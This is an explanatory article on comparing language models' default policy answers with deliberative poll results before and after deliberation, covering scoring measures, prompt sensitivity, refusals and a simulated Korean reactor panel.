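# Language model opinions compared with public opinion before and after deliberation

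## What deliberative polls measure and why models are compared with them

A deliberative poll surveys the same people twice, before and after they read about an issue, discuss it in small groups and question experts. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, came up with the method in 1988. Organisers have since run more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*.

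Each deliberative poll asks people the same questions before and after they deliberate. A large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can answer those questions too, and its answers may be closer to what people thought before deliberating or to what they thought after. Which is closer remains an open question, and no published study appears to have compared models' own answers with both surveys across many polls. The evidence so far comes from related experiments in which chatbots discuss the polled issues with people, or models play the part of the participants.

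### How a deliberative poll runs

Fishkin started from the complaint that people answer ordinary polls even about issues they haven't studied. One person's vote hardly ever decides anything, so most people have little reason to study the arguments about, say, a nuclear power plant. Social scientists call this "rational ignorance". In *Why deliberative polling?*, an article in the Korea JoongAng Daily, Fishkin recalls that many Americans once gave pollsters their opinions of the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law that never existed.

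A deliberative poll begins with a random sample. For America in One Room, a national poll held in Dallas in September 2019, the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago drew registered voters from its standing survey panel. Before seeing any material from the project, participants filled in a questionnaire that asked them to rate 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). These pre-deliberation answers are therefore roughly what an ordinary poll would have found.

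Participants then received a briefing booklet with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. A nonpartisan advisory committee and subject experts with opposing views had checked it for balance and accuracy. Participants split at random into groups of about 13 and stayed in the same group all weekend. A moderator ran each discussion; Fishkin specifies that moderators keep the talk civil and impart no knowledge themselves. Each group also agreed on questions for a plenary session, where experts who disagreed with one another answered them. The Dallas programme alternated between group discussions and plenaries, 90 minutes each, from Thursday to Sunday.

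Just before leaving, everyone answered the questionnaire again, in confidence. Unlike citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries, the group did not work towards a joint recommendation. Fishkin and colleagues see this as an advantage of the deliberative poll, because people can change their minds or keep their views without pressure to agree with the group.

Where they can, organisers also recruit a control group, whose members answer both questionnaires but receive no briefing and join no discussion. America in One Room had 844 controls alongside the 523 participants who finished. Controls are needed because people's answers change a little between questionnaires even without deliberation. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) examined two large online polls and found that the spread of opinion generally narrowed among controls. Without a control group, researchers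 comparing answers before and after would have attributed that narrowing to deliberation.

### What the second survey is meant to show

Fishkin explains in the Korea JoongAng Daily article that a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people would think about an issue if they could consider it under "good conditions". The post-deliberation answers are therefore not a forecast of later ordinary polls, since most of the public will never spend a weekend on the subject.

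The claim holds only if the participants resemble the public, in their opinions as well as their age and sex, and the conditions really were good. Getting participants who resemble the public is harder than drawing a random sample, because people can decline to come. Korean data give some reason to check the conditions too. In *Compensation to Local Residents*, Kim and Yim (2018) studied written answers from the end of a 2017 poll on two nuclear reactors and found many demands for compensation and safety measures for people living nearby. The briefing materials had barely touched on this subject, but one side's closing presentation had dwelt on it just before the last survey, and Kim and Yim attributed the demands to recency. Their evidence is circumstantial, since they had no comparison group that missed the presentation, but it is a reminder that good conditions depend on many small decisions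 about who speaks when. Whether post-deliberation answers deserve more authority than pre-deliberation ones is a separate, normative question.

The changes can be large, as three proposals from America in One Room show. The percentages below come from the organisers' executive summary, *America in One Room*, and the average ratings come from Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), an entry in an online catalogue of public participation projects.

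| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 47% | 74% | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 54% | 39% | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Reduce the number of refugees who may resettle in the US | 37% | 22% | 5.0 | 3.4 |

The control group changed little over the same period. Participants' scores on factual questions about the topics also rose from 46% to 60%, while the control group's rose by one percentage point.

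These are some of the more dramatic results, and most of the people who publish them also run the polls. Opinions on many other proposals changed less. For example, the average rating for letting anyone buy into a public health plan like Medicare was about 7.1 before the weekend and did not change significantly.

### The polls that researchers have used with models

Six polls come up repeatedly in work on language models. Three of them are American and share the name America in One Room. The first met in Dallas in 2019. In the second, held online in September 2021, 962 people considered options on climate and energy, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* page on that event. In the third, held in June 2023, nearly 600 people considered 76 proposals on democratic reform, including voter registration and changes to the Supreme Court, according to the lab's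 *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* (2023).

Two more come from Meta, the owner of Facebook, which consults the public about its products through what it calls Community Forums. The December 2022 forum was about bullying and harassment in virtual-reality spaces, and Meta reports a sample of 6,488 people in 32 countries. The 2023 forum asked how AI chatbots should behave, for instance whether they should seem human and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with them. *Navigating the Future of AI*, from the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab (CDDRL), reports that this forum had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with a separate control group in each country.

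The Korean government used its poll to decide whether to finish two part-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had stopped work on them in 2017, then turned to public deliberation after an outcry. According to Participedia, a committee surveyed 20,000 people, picked 500 from the nearly 6,000 who were willing to take part, and gave them a month of reading, online lectures and question sessions before a three-day meeting. Of the 471 who finished, 59.5% wanted construction to resume, and Moon accepted the result.

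Most of the support in that figure existed before the panel deliberated. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's answers in successive surveys, counting only people who took a side. Support for resuming was 57.0% before any information, 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% after the three-day meeting. Because these shares exclude undecided people, and individuals may have switched in both directions, a steady total does not mean that nobody's view changed. A model that matched the Korean panel perfectly on this one question would be about equally close to the public before and after deliberation. Telling which of the two a model is closer to requires a good number of questions on which the average moved.

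### Why researchers would want this comparison

Researchers who study the opinions of language models usually give a model questions from an existing survey and measure how close its answers are to those of the human respondents, often as an alignment score from 0 to 1. The human answers usually come from an ordinary survey, whose respondents may not have thought about the question before being asked. A model that rated the $15 minimum wage at 4.6 would seem out of step with Americans if compared with the answers given in Dallas before deliberation, but would exactly match the average answer given afterward.

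Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, make the fullest case for using deliberative polls as a standard for AI. They study how talking to a chatbot changes people's opinions, and how to tell a healthy influence from a manipulative one. They argue that people of different politics, who will never agree on which way a chatbot should push its users, might still agree that a balanced discussion among a random group of citizens is a fair way for opinions to change. Participants also learn facts, and those who change their minds do so for reasons they recognise as their own. The opinion shifts in past polls can therefore serve as a standard for judging the shifts that chatbots cause. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from the three American polls and the US part of Meta's 2023 forum. (They date the democratic reform poll to 2022, but it took place in June 2023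 according to Stanford's announcement.) Their experiment does not show how the chatbots would answer if asked about the 65 proposals directly.

A model's answer to a survey question depends heavily on whom the model is supposed to be. A default answer comes from a prompt that contains the question and no role. A persona answer comes from a prompt that tells the model to respond as a particular person, such as a 62-year-old woman from Busan with a high-school education. Jang and colleagues obtained both kinds from GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, on eight policy questions from two ordinary Korean surveys. One question was whether limited funds for the climate crisis should go first to adaptation, meaning defences against floods and heat waves, or to renewable energy. Adaptation was favoured by 70% of people in the human survey, 97% of the model's answers with a full persona, and 1% of its answers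 with no persona.

Across all eight questions, the model's default answers differed from the Korean public's by an average of 41 percentage points. Telling the model it was "a Korean citizen" only reduced the gap to 39 points. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30, and also adding a full life story left it at 31.

The 41-point gap is a failure for anyone who wants to replace survey respondents with software, but it does not show whether the model's answers resemble those of people who have deliberated. The default prompt does not ask the model to imitate the Korean public, and no sample of Koreans was convened to deliberate on these eight questions, so we cannot tell whether deliberation would have moved people towards the model's answers or further away. Default answers are still the right ones to use here, because persona answers test how well a model can portray someone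 else, and the comparison with deliberators concerns the position it takes without a persona.

### Informed judgement or political lean

Models may already answer rather like people who have been through a deliberative poll. Developers train them on text that must include arguments for and against most policies that organisers would put in a briefing booklet. Further training then teaches them to lay out reasons on several sides of a contested question. A citizen in Dallas got something like this from the booklet and the expert panels. If exposure to balanced arguments is what changes deliberators' opinions, a model's default answers might be close to the post-deliberation average without any deliberation. We call this the informed-deliberator hypothesis.

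Evidence cited by deliberative pollsters themselves raises a problem for the hypothesis. Fishkin and colleagues point to two earlier studies that separated the parts of the process, in which people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that discussion causes much of the change, and a model has not discussed anything with fellow citizens. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that people often skim what they receive in the post, or that training text is full of other people's arguments with each other, but both replies are guesses at present. Hewitt and colleagues also caution, about their own comparison, that a close match in opinions would not prove that models and deliberators reached them in the same way.

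The rival explanation is that a model has a political lean, picked up from its training text or from the people who rated its answers, and that this lean affects all its answers. Jang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Taubenfeld and others in which models playing partisans in a debate drifted towards the underlying model's own stance, whatever their persona. This suggests that models have stances that persist when they play a role. Such a lean can be mistaken for informed judgement. If deliberators in a poll move left, a left-leaning model will be nearer to their post-deliberation answers even if it has not weighed any reasons.

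America in One Room is useful here because its participants moved left on refugees and right on the minimum wage. Support for cutting refugee numbers fell, with Republican support dropping from 66% to 34%. Support for a $15 minimum wage also fell, by 23 points among Democrats. A model that consistently leans left should reject the refugee cut and favour the wage rise, so it would be near the participants' post-deliberation answers on refugees but their pre-deliberation answers on wages. A model that resembled an informed deliberator should be close to the post-deliberation answers on both.

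The two explanations could both be partly right or both be wrong. Most opinions in a model's training text come from people who never deliberated in Fishkin's sense, so a model that mainly reproduced those opinions would be closest to the public's views before deliberation.

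## What it means to be closer to one survey than the other

The easiest way to compare a model with the two surveys is one question at a time. On the Trans-Pacific Partnership question from Dallas, for example, the average rating rose from 5.7 before deliberation to 7.4 after it. A model that rates the proposal at 7 is 1.3 points from the first average and 0.4 from the second, so it is closer to the post-deliberation answer.

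A model that rates it at 10 is also closer to the post-deliberation answer (2.6 points away, against 4.3), even though the public before deliberating was only 1.7 points from that answer. On a single question, a model is closer to the second survey whenever its answer falls on that survey's side of the midpoint, which is 6.55 here. Every model falls on one side or the other, so one question is weak evidence of which survey a model resembles.

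### Comparing whole distributions

An average of 5 can come from a public in which everyone answers 5, or from one split evenly between 0 and 10. The Wasserstein distance compares the whole spread of answers. It is the smallest average change per person that would turn one set of answers into the other. If half of a group would have to move from 2 to 5 and the other half already matches, the distance is 1.5.

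When the options are one step apart, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of one difference for each option except the last. Each is the difference, ignoring the sign, between the shares of people in the two groups who chose that option or a lower one.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced this measure for models, which they compared with 60 US demographic groups on opinion-poll questions. Their score for one question is

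score = 1 − W/(N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of ordered options. W can be at most N − 1, when everyone in the group picks one end of the scale and the model always picks the other. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1, and the average over all questions is the alignment score. Researchers still use the dataset: Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built their training experiments on it.

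When a question has only two options, W is the difference between the shares of the two groups choosing a given option. The average gap of 41 percentage points that Jang and colleagues found between GPT-6-sol's default answers and the Korean public's is therefore equivalent to an alignment score of 0.59.

Comparing averages and comparing distributions can give different answers about which survey a model is closer to. Suppose half the public rates a proposal at 2 and half at 8. After deliberating, half rate it at 3 and half at 7. A model always answers 5. The public's average is 5 both times, so by averages the model matches both surveys. But before deliberation everyone is 3 points away from the model, which gives a score of 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Afterwards everyone is 2 points away, and the score is 0.8.

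The rise in the score does not show that the model shares the deliberators' moderation, because a model that takes one camp's side by always answering 3 gets the same two scores. Before deliberation, half the public is 1 point away from that answer and half is 5 points away, an average distance of 3 points. Afterwards, half the public gives the same answer as the model and half is 4 points away, an average distance of 2 points.

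When a model always gives the same answer, W is the average distance between that answer and people's answers. If the model is near the middle of public opinion, W tends to fall whenever people's answers move closer together, which also happens in control groups. In Meta's 2022 forum, Goyal and colleagues found that variance (a measure of spread) fell by 6.8% among controls on the median question, compared with 4.0% among deliberators. So a model with middling answers might well score better against the second survey than the first even when people had only filled in the questionnaire twice. Researchers should therefore also score the model against both of the control group's surveys, and credit deliberation only with an improvement that the controls don't show.

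Models that nearly always give the same answer are not rare. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-6-sol without a persona chose the same option at least 99% of the time on six of the eight Korean questions, while the public never split more unevenly than 70 to 30. When a model's answers vary, the variation comes from randomness in text generation or changes in the prompt, and doesn't represent disagreement among people. Distribution scores are worth reporting because much earlier work uses them, but for default answers the average seems more natural to compare.

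### Comparing averages over many questions

To use many questions at once, list the public's average answers before deliberation as a, its average answers afterwards as b, and the model's average answers as m, all on the same scale. The position coefficient is

λ = (m − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists question by question and adding the products, and |b − a|² is the sum of the squared shifts. A model that matches the pre-deliberation averages has λ = 0, and one that matches the post-deliberation averages has λ = 1. A negative λ means that the model differs from the pre-deliberation averages in the opposite direction from the deliberators' shift.

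We can also get the same number by calculating what fraction of the way from a to b the model lies on each question, then averaging these fractions weighted by the squared shifts. A question on which the public moved 1.6 points counts 64 times as much as one on which it moved 0.2. This is mostly good, since a shift of 0.2 may be chance, but a few questions with large shifts can decide the result.

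λ also settles which survey is closer overall. Since m − b = (m − a) − (b − a), squaring gives

|m − b|² = |m − a|² − 2(m − a)·(b − a) + |b − a|²

By the definition of λ, the product in the middle equals λ|b − a|². Rearranging, we get

|m − a|² − |m − b|² = |b − a|²(2λ − 1)

The left side is positive when the model is closer to the post-deliberation answers. If opinion moved, |b − a|² is positive, so the model is closer to the post-deliberation answers exactly when λ is greater than 1/2.

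Here is an invented example with three questions, each on a 0–10 scale:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public before deliberation (a) | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Public after deliberation (b) | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Model (m) | 8 | 3 | 7 |

The shifts are 1, −0.5 and 1, and their squares sum to 2.25. The model differs from the pre-deliberation public by 3, −3 and 3. Multiplying each difference by its shift and adding the products gives 3 + 1.5 + 3 = 7.5, so λ = 7.5/2.25 = 3.33. The model's squared distance is 27 from the pre-deliberation answers and 14.25 from the post-deliberation answers. The difference, 12.75, matches the formula.

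So the model is clearly closer to the post-deliberation answers. But its distance from them is the square root of 14.25, about 3.8, whereas the public's answers before deliberation were only 1.5 away. The answers of people who hadn't deliberated are therefore a much better guide to what the deliberators ended up thinking than this model's answers are.

On every question, the model differs from the original public in the same direction as the deliberators, but by much more. It lies 3.5 points beyond the deliberators along the line from a to b and 1.4 points to the side of that line, so most of its remaining distance from them is overshoot. A strong political lean could produce this pattern if the deliberators happened to move the same way. Anyone who reports λ should therefore also report the remaining distance, |m − b|, alongside the size of the public's move, |b − a|.

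Liu and colleagues use a cruder measure of which of two groups a model is closer to. They keep only the questions on which the groups' most common answers differ, and count how often the model agrees with each group. This measure is easy to understand, and no single question can dominate it, but it would discard most of the data from a deliberative poll. For example, support for cutting refugee numbers fell sharply in Dallas, but it was below 50% both before and after deliberation, so a count based on majorities would not reflect the change.

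### How much the choice of survey can change a score

A detour is never shorter than the direct route. This is the triangle inequality, and the Wasserstein distance obeys it. Getting from the model's answers to the pre-deliberation answers by way of the post-deliberation answers is at least as long as going directly, and the same holds with the surveys swapped. Together these give

|W(m, a) − W(m, b)| ≤ W(a, b)

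where the letters now stand for whole distributions of answers. In words, switching from one survey to the other can't change a model's distance by more than the distance between the surveys. Dividing by N − 1 gives the most that the score can change. In the example with two camps, everyone moved by one point, so the limit is 1/10, and the model's score did rise by the full 0.1.

The same limit holds for ordinary distances between lists of averages. In the three-question example, the model's distances from the two surveys are 5.2 and 3.8, a difference of 1.4, and the surveys are 1.5 apart. The limit does not hold for squared distances, which is one reason to take their square roots before reporting them.

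The limit depends only on the poll, so researchers can calculate it before querying any model. In the Korean reactor poll, support for resuming construction rose by 2.2 percentage points, so no model's score could change by more than 0.022. The same limit applies to published scores if they are recalculated using public opinion after deliberation as the reference.

Averages alone are not enough to calculate W(a, b) when there are more than two options. If as many people move up as down, the average can stay the same while the distribution changes a great deal, so the shift in the average is only a lower limit on W(a, b). The average amount by which individual participants changed their answers is an upper limit, because moving each person from their first answer to their second is one way to turn the first survey into the second, though often not the one that requires the least movement.

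### Asking the model

This comparison assumes that the model has an average answer to measure. But its answer can depend on details that shouldn't matter, and some of these details shift it more than a typical deliberative poll shifts participants' opinions.

The order of the options is the clearest example. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for half of the samples and found that average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is more than the public moved on the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The model was small, with about 3.5 billion parameters, but *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) also found large effects in bigger open models. Those models stood in for real people in Chile, France and Brazil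 and chose between pairs of policy proposals. Swapping the positions of the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the choices.

Order effects are much smaller in other tests. When *AuAu* (2026) reversed the answer options on a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes, models' average scores hardly changed, and the correlation between the two versions was 0.93. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 attempts, 12 of which had the options reversed. Order effects in that study were mostly small, with GPT-5-mini the main exception. Many current models may therefore be fairly robust to option order, but the only way to know whether a particular model is robust is to test it. Presenting the options in each order half the time takes almost no extra effort and cancels a simple preference for whatever comes first.

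Looking at the results for each order of the options separately, before averaging them, can also show whether a model is choosing by position. Jang and colleagues set GPT-6-sol to give its most likely answer and shuffled the order of the options. Without a persona, the model chose one of their two housing policies 49% of the time. A result near 50% could mean that it picked the first option every time, or the second every time, in which case it had no view on housing to compare with anyone's.

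Wording is harder to deal with, because a paraphrase can change what the question means. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models a 62-statement political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. When the language changed from English to Spanish or French, four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places on a given political axis, though some of the pairs were nearly tied to begin with. The broad pattern held under new translations and paraphrases, but particular language effects changed in size and sometimes in direction.

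The effect of the question's language also varies by model. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 48 Swiss referendums to models in the country's four national languages. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 98% of the referendums, and a Mistral model did so on only 50%. A model compared with the Brazilian participants in Meta's forum should therefore get the same questions they did, in Portuguese. Barmettler also found that a model's position on a political questionnaire didn't predict how it voted in the referendums, so researchers can't infer a model's answers to a deliberative poll from its position on a political scale.

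Repeating a poll question a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of how a model responds to that one wording, though there is an argument for using only that wording, since it is the only one participants in the deliberative poll saw. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show how misleading such precision can be. They wrote 50 ways for a customer to say that they wanted sneakers, split them into two sets, and asked models playing shoppers whether they would buy the product too. Both sets described the same thing, so a test at the usual 5% level should have found a difference about 5% of the time. With some combinations of shoppers, phrasings and repeats, standard tests found one more than 80% of the time, because a given phrasing tended to push all the simulated shoppers in the same direction while the tests treated each shopper as independent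 evidence.

Helm and Priebe also found that, for a fixed number of queries, asking 20 phrasings 5 times each detected real differences far better than asking 5 phrasings 20 times each. Some repeats are still necessary, because 16% of answers changed when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6-sol personas the same question again with no discussion in between. A sensible compromise would be to treat the result from the poll's original wording as the main one, and to check whether the model stays on the same side of λ = 1/2 across careful paraphrases.

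Each question should also go into a fresh conversation, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a model's earlier answers shape its later ones, and that how much they do so varies between models and even between releases of the same model. Although the human participants answered the whole questionnaire in one sitting, question order may affect people and models differently. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), changing the order of two questions about affordable housing shifted the results for all four models tested, while the shift among human respondents was indistinguishable from zero. The study didn't test whether the models were more sensitive than the humans, so this is only suggestive.

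### Refusals and people with no opinion

Some models decline to take a position on political questions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, asked six AI systems whether abortion should be legal, then pressed each twice for a direct answer. When the user had revealed nothing about their own views, GPT-5.5 declined to take a position 2% of the time, and the other five declined at least 98% of the time. Timoneda counted as a refusal any answer that set out both sides without choosing one.

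Researchers often score refusals at the middle of the scale, which can make a model look moderate when it isn't. DeepSeek's system refused most of Timoneda's abortion questions, but when it answered, its average ranged from 0.1 out of 10 (illegal in nearly all cases) for strongly conservative users to 8.2 for liberal ones. Scoring its refusals at 5 hides nearly all of that difference. This method is especially bad for comparisons with deliberators, because a model that refused every question would score the same as the model that always answers 5, and would look closer to the deliberators whenever the public's answers drew together.

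Dropping the questions a model refuses is also a problem, because they are unlikely to be typical. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) left out survey questions that at least one model refused completely. These included the two that human respondents most often declined to answer, one about their own left-right political position and one about whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Refusals also depend on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of Barmettler's referendums when given a brief summary in German, but on only 13% when given the full official booklet.

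It is better to report the refusal rate separately, as both Timoneda and Santurkar and colleagues do, and then show how much the refusals could matter. Suppose a model answers 8 on half of the attempts and refuses on the other half. Its average would be 4 if every refusal counted as 0, and 9 if every refusal counted as 10. If λ is above 1/2 at both extremes, the refusals don't affect which survey is closer. If it is above 1/2 at only one extreme, we can't tell which survey the model is closer to.

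People also decline to answer, and in these polls they did so less often after deliberation. Goyal and colleagues report that the share of "no opinion" responses fell from 7.3% to 3.3% in Meta's 2022 forum and from 9.2% to 5.9% in the 2023 forum. In a 2021 poll at US colleges and universities, it fell from 14.0% to 3.2%. This can shift an average even if nobody changes their mind. If 90% of participants average 5 in both surveys, and the remaining 10% have no opinion at first but later answer 8, the average rises from 5 to 5.3.

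Goyal and colleagues avoid this by using only people who gave a number both times. That seems the right main analysis for λ, because it measures the same people at both points. But it leaves out people who formed an opinion during deliberation, which is part of what deliberation is for, so a second analysis should include everyone who gave a number in either survey.

### How uncertain the result is

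Both surveys are samples, so a and b also have sampling error. If ratings of a proposal have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of the 523 participants in Dallas has a standard error of about 0.13. An error of that size hardly matters for a shift of 1.7 points, but it could hide a shift of 0.1.

Sampling error also pulls λ towards 1/2 if the two surveys are about equally noisy. The pre-deliberation averages, a, appear in both factors of the numerator, (m − a)·(b − a), so chance errors in them add to it even if opinion never really changed. Errors in both a and b add to the denominator, |b − a|², so chance adds roughly twice as much there. A λ of 0.5 could therefore mean that a model is halfway between the two surveys, or that opinion barely changed between them. One remedy is to split the participants at random into two halves and use a different half for each factor in the products,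 so that the errors in the two factors are no longer correlated.

Researchers usually estimate the remaining uncertainty by resampling. They draw a new set of participants at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, recalculate λ, and do this thousands of times. They have to keep each person's two answers together and, ideally, whole discussion groups too, because members of a group influence one another. Goyal and colleagues found that when a group spoke more favourably about a proposal, its members' ratings rose more, including those of members who hadn't spoken about it.

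Answers also cluster by question. If a researcher asks a model 65 questions 20 times each, the 1,300 answers provide much less evidence than 1,300 independent answers would. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey sampling, the design effect 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per question and ρ is how strongly answers to the same question resemble one another. With n = 20 and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 16.2, so the 1,300 answers are worth about 80 independent ones, and the true standard error is about four times the one calculated by treating every answer as independent. *evalci* (2026) cites an analysis by Miller in which correct standard errors were sometimes more than three times the ones researchers typically report.

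*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) solves this problem by resampling whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. Goyal and colleagues also resample questions, 10,000 times, for their results on human opinion change. For distribution scores, it also helps to take the difference between the model's two scores on each question before averaging. Some questions are much harder to match than others, and subtracting removes most of that variation.

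Even 65 questions may provide too few independent clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that this kind of error estimate needs about 50, and the 65 proposals that Hewitt and colleagues assembled come from only four polls. Questions from the same poll share participants and some briefing materials. If the Dallas participants happened to be unusually open to free trade, every trade question would be off in the same direction, and resampling the questions wouldn't reveal it. Resampling whole polls would, but with only four polls the estimate would be very rough.

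## What comparisons with real deliberative polls have found

Nobody appears to have published a value of λ or any other comparison of a model's default answers with both the before and after surveys from a set of deliberative polls.

Two recent papers come close to comparing language models' own opinions with public opinion before and after deliberation. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had models play the participants in the 2019 America in One Room poll and compared how human and simulated opinions moved. Their only run without a persona covered a single question, and they report no result for it. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), model agents answer a survey before and after discussing an issue with one another, so both sets of answers come from models.

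The two closest studies are by Jang and colleagues and by Hewitt and colleagues. Jang and colleagues compared models with a real panel at three points in its deliberation, but they had the models play panel members. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, which compared changes in opinion across 65 proposals, the participants had talked to a chatbot.

### Models in the role of the Korean reactor panel

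For each of six models, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from records of the first survey on the Shin-Kori reactors in 2017. Each agent was a model given a short profile of one real respondent, with age, sex, province, occupation and party. They chose records so that the mix of initial opinion, sex and age matched the panel's. In the main experiment, they did not give the agents their respondents' opinions on the reactors.

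The agents first answered with no information, then answered again after reading two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, one for resuming construction and one for halting it. They then debated in 83 groups of six. In each of three rounds, every agent read the discussion so far and spoke once. In a separate run, which the researchers call a sealed monologue, the same agents also spoke three times but saw only their own earlier statements.

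The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side. The panel's figures come from surveys taken before it received any information, after the study materials and after the three-day meeting.

| | Before information | After reading | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
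| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Before any information was given, only Claude-Haiku-5.5 was close enough to the panel that chance could explain the gap. The models were better at ranking groups by level of support. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model. But their estimates for each group were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

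We can compare each model's figure in the first column with the panel's 57.0% before deliberation and 59.2% after it to see which survey the model starts closer to.

| | Starting share | Distance from 57.0 | Distance from 59.2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 5.6 | 7.8 | −2.5 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 10.0 | 12.2 | −4.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 13.8 | 16.0 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 28.3 | 30.5 | −12.9 |
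| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 32.0 | 29.8 | 14.5 |

Four models start closer to the pre-deliberation figure and two start closer to the post-deliberation figure, but this split means almost nothing because the two figures are only 2.2 points apart, about the size of the sampling error in a single survey of 471 people. Any share below 58.1% is closer to the first survey, and any share above it is closer to the last. GPT-6-sol and GPT-6-luna fall into different groups only because GPT-6-sol underestimates support and GPT-6-luna overestimates it, by similar amounts. None of the six models falls between the two surveys, so each is exactly 2.2 points closer to one than to the other, no matter how far it is from both.

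After the discussion, all six models are below 58.1%, which puts them closer to the panel before it deliberated. GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash went from too much support for the reactors to too little. Judged only by the nearest survey, these two would seem to have changed from resembling the public after deliberation to resembling it before.

### The undecided

These percentages leave out undecided people, so they don't show one large change in the panel. Jang and colleagues also report answers to a version of the question with "I reserve judgment" as a third option, and the share choosing it fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Combined with the shares above, these figures imply that support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The two sides therefore kept nearly the same relative size, even though about a third of the panel moved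 from undecided to one of them.

With a shift that large, it is more informative to ask which survey each model is closer to. Before receiving information, 11% of GPT-6-sol agents were undecided, compared with 20% for DeepSeek-V4.1, 31% for Qwen-3.8-flash, 37% for GPT-4.1-mini, 46% for Claude-Haiku-5.5 and 67% for GPT-6-luna. By this measure, GPT-6-sol starts closer to the panel after deliberation, and the other five models start closer to the panel before deliberation, though DeepSeek-V4.1 does so only narrowly.

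It isn't clear how much this similarity shows, because a citizen who reserves judgement may not have thought about nuclear power yet, whereas a model may do so because its developer trained it to avoid taking sides. The agents' answers after the discussion don't settle the question, since 27% of Claude-Haiku-5.5's agents were still undecided, but no more than 9% of any other model's were. The similarity to the panel is still real, and it brought the agents' answers nearer to the panel's final ones. To match the panel's final three-way split, between 13% and 29% of a model's agents would have had to change their answers, compared with about 33% of the panel at the start. By the same measure, two random samples from the same public would differ by about 3%.

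### What moved the agents

The panel's support for resuming rose by 2.3 points after a month of study. Reading the summaries lowered support in five of the six models, by 28 points for Qwen-3.8-flash. Qwen-3.8-flash and GPT-6-luna were then both within sampling error of the panel, but they had reached its figure by moving in the opposite direction. A comparison of only those answers would miss this difference and suggest that the two models matched an informed public.

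The summaries may be part of the reason. Jang and colleagues wrote them for the experiment and made them equally long, but they may not have been equally persuasive. The case for halting mentions Fukushima, a nearby earthquake and the 3.8 million people who live within 30 km of the site, while much of the case for resuming is about sunk costs, electricity prices and exports. The panel had a month of reading and lectures, so no single paragraph could have mattered as much to its members.

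The panel's figure hardly changed during the three-day meeting. The agents' discussions moved some models by as much as 18 points, and all six ended with a majority for halting construction, though GPT-4.1-mini's majority was tiny. The monologues produced similar final figures. The largest difference between the two conditions was about 9 points, for Claude-Haiku-5.5, and the other models differed by 6 points or less. Most of the movement therefore does not seem to depend on what the agents heard from each other.

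Jang and colleagues found the same thing in a separate set of debates on Korean environmental and family policy. They put three agents from each side in a group and counted how many changed sides over three rounds. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% changed sides in debates and 39% to 44% in monologues. For five of the six models, the average final number of agents on each side was nearly the same in both conditions.

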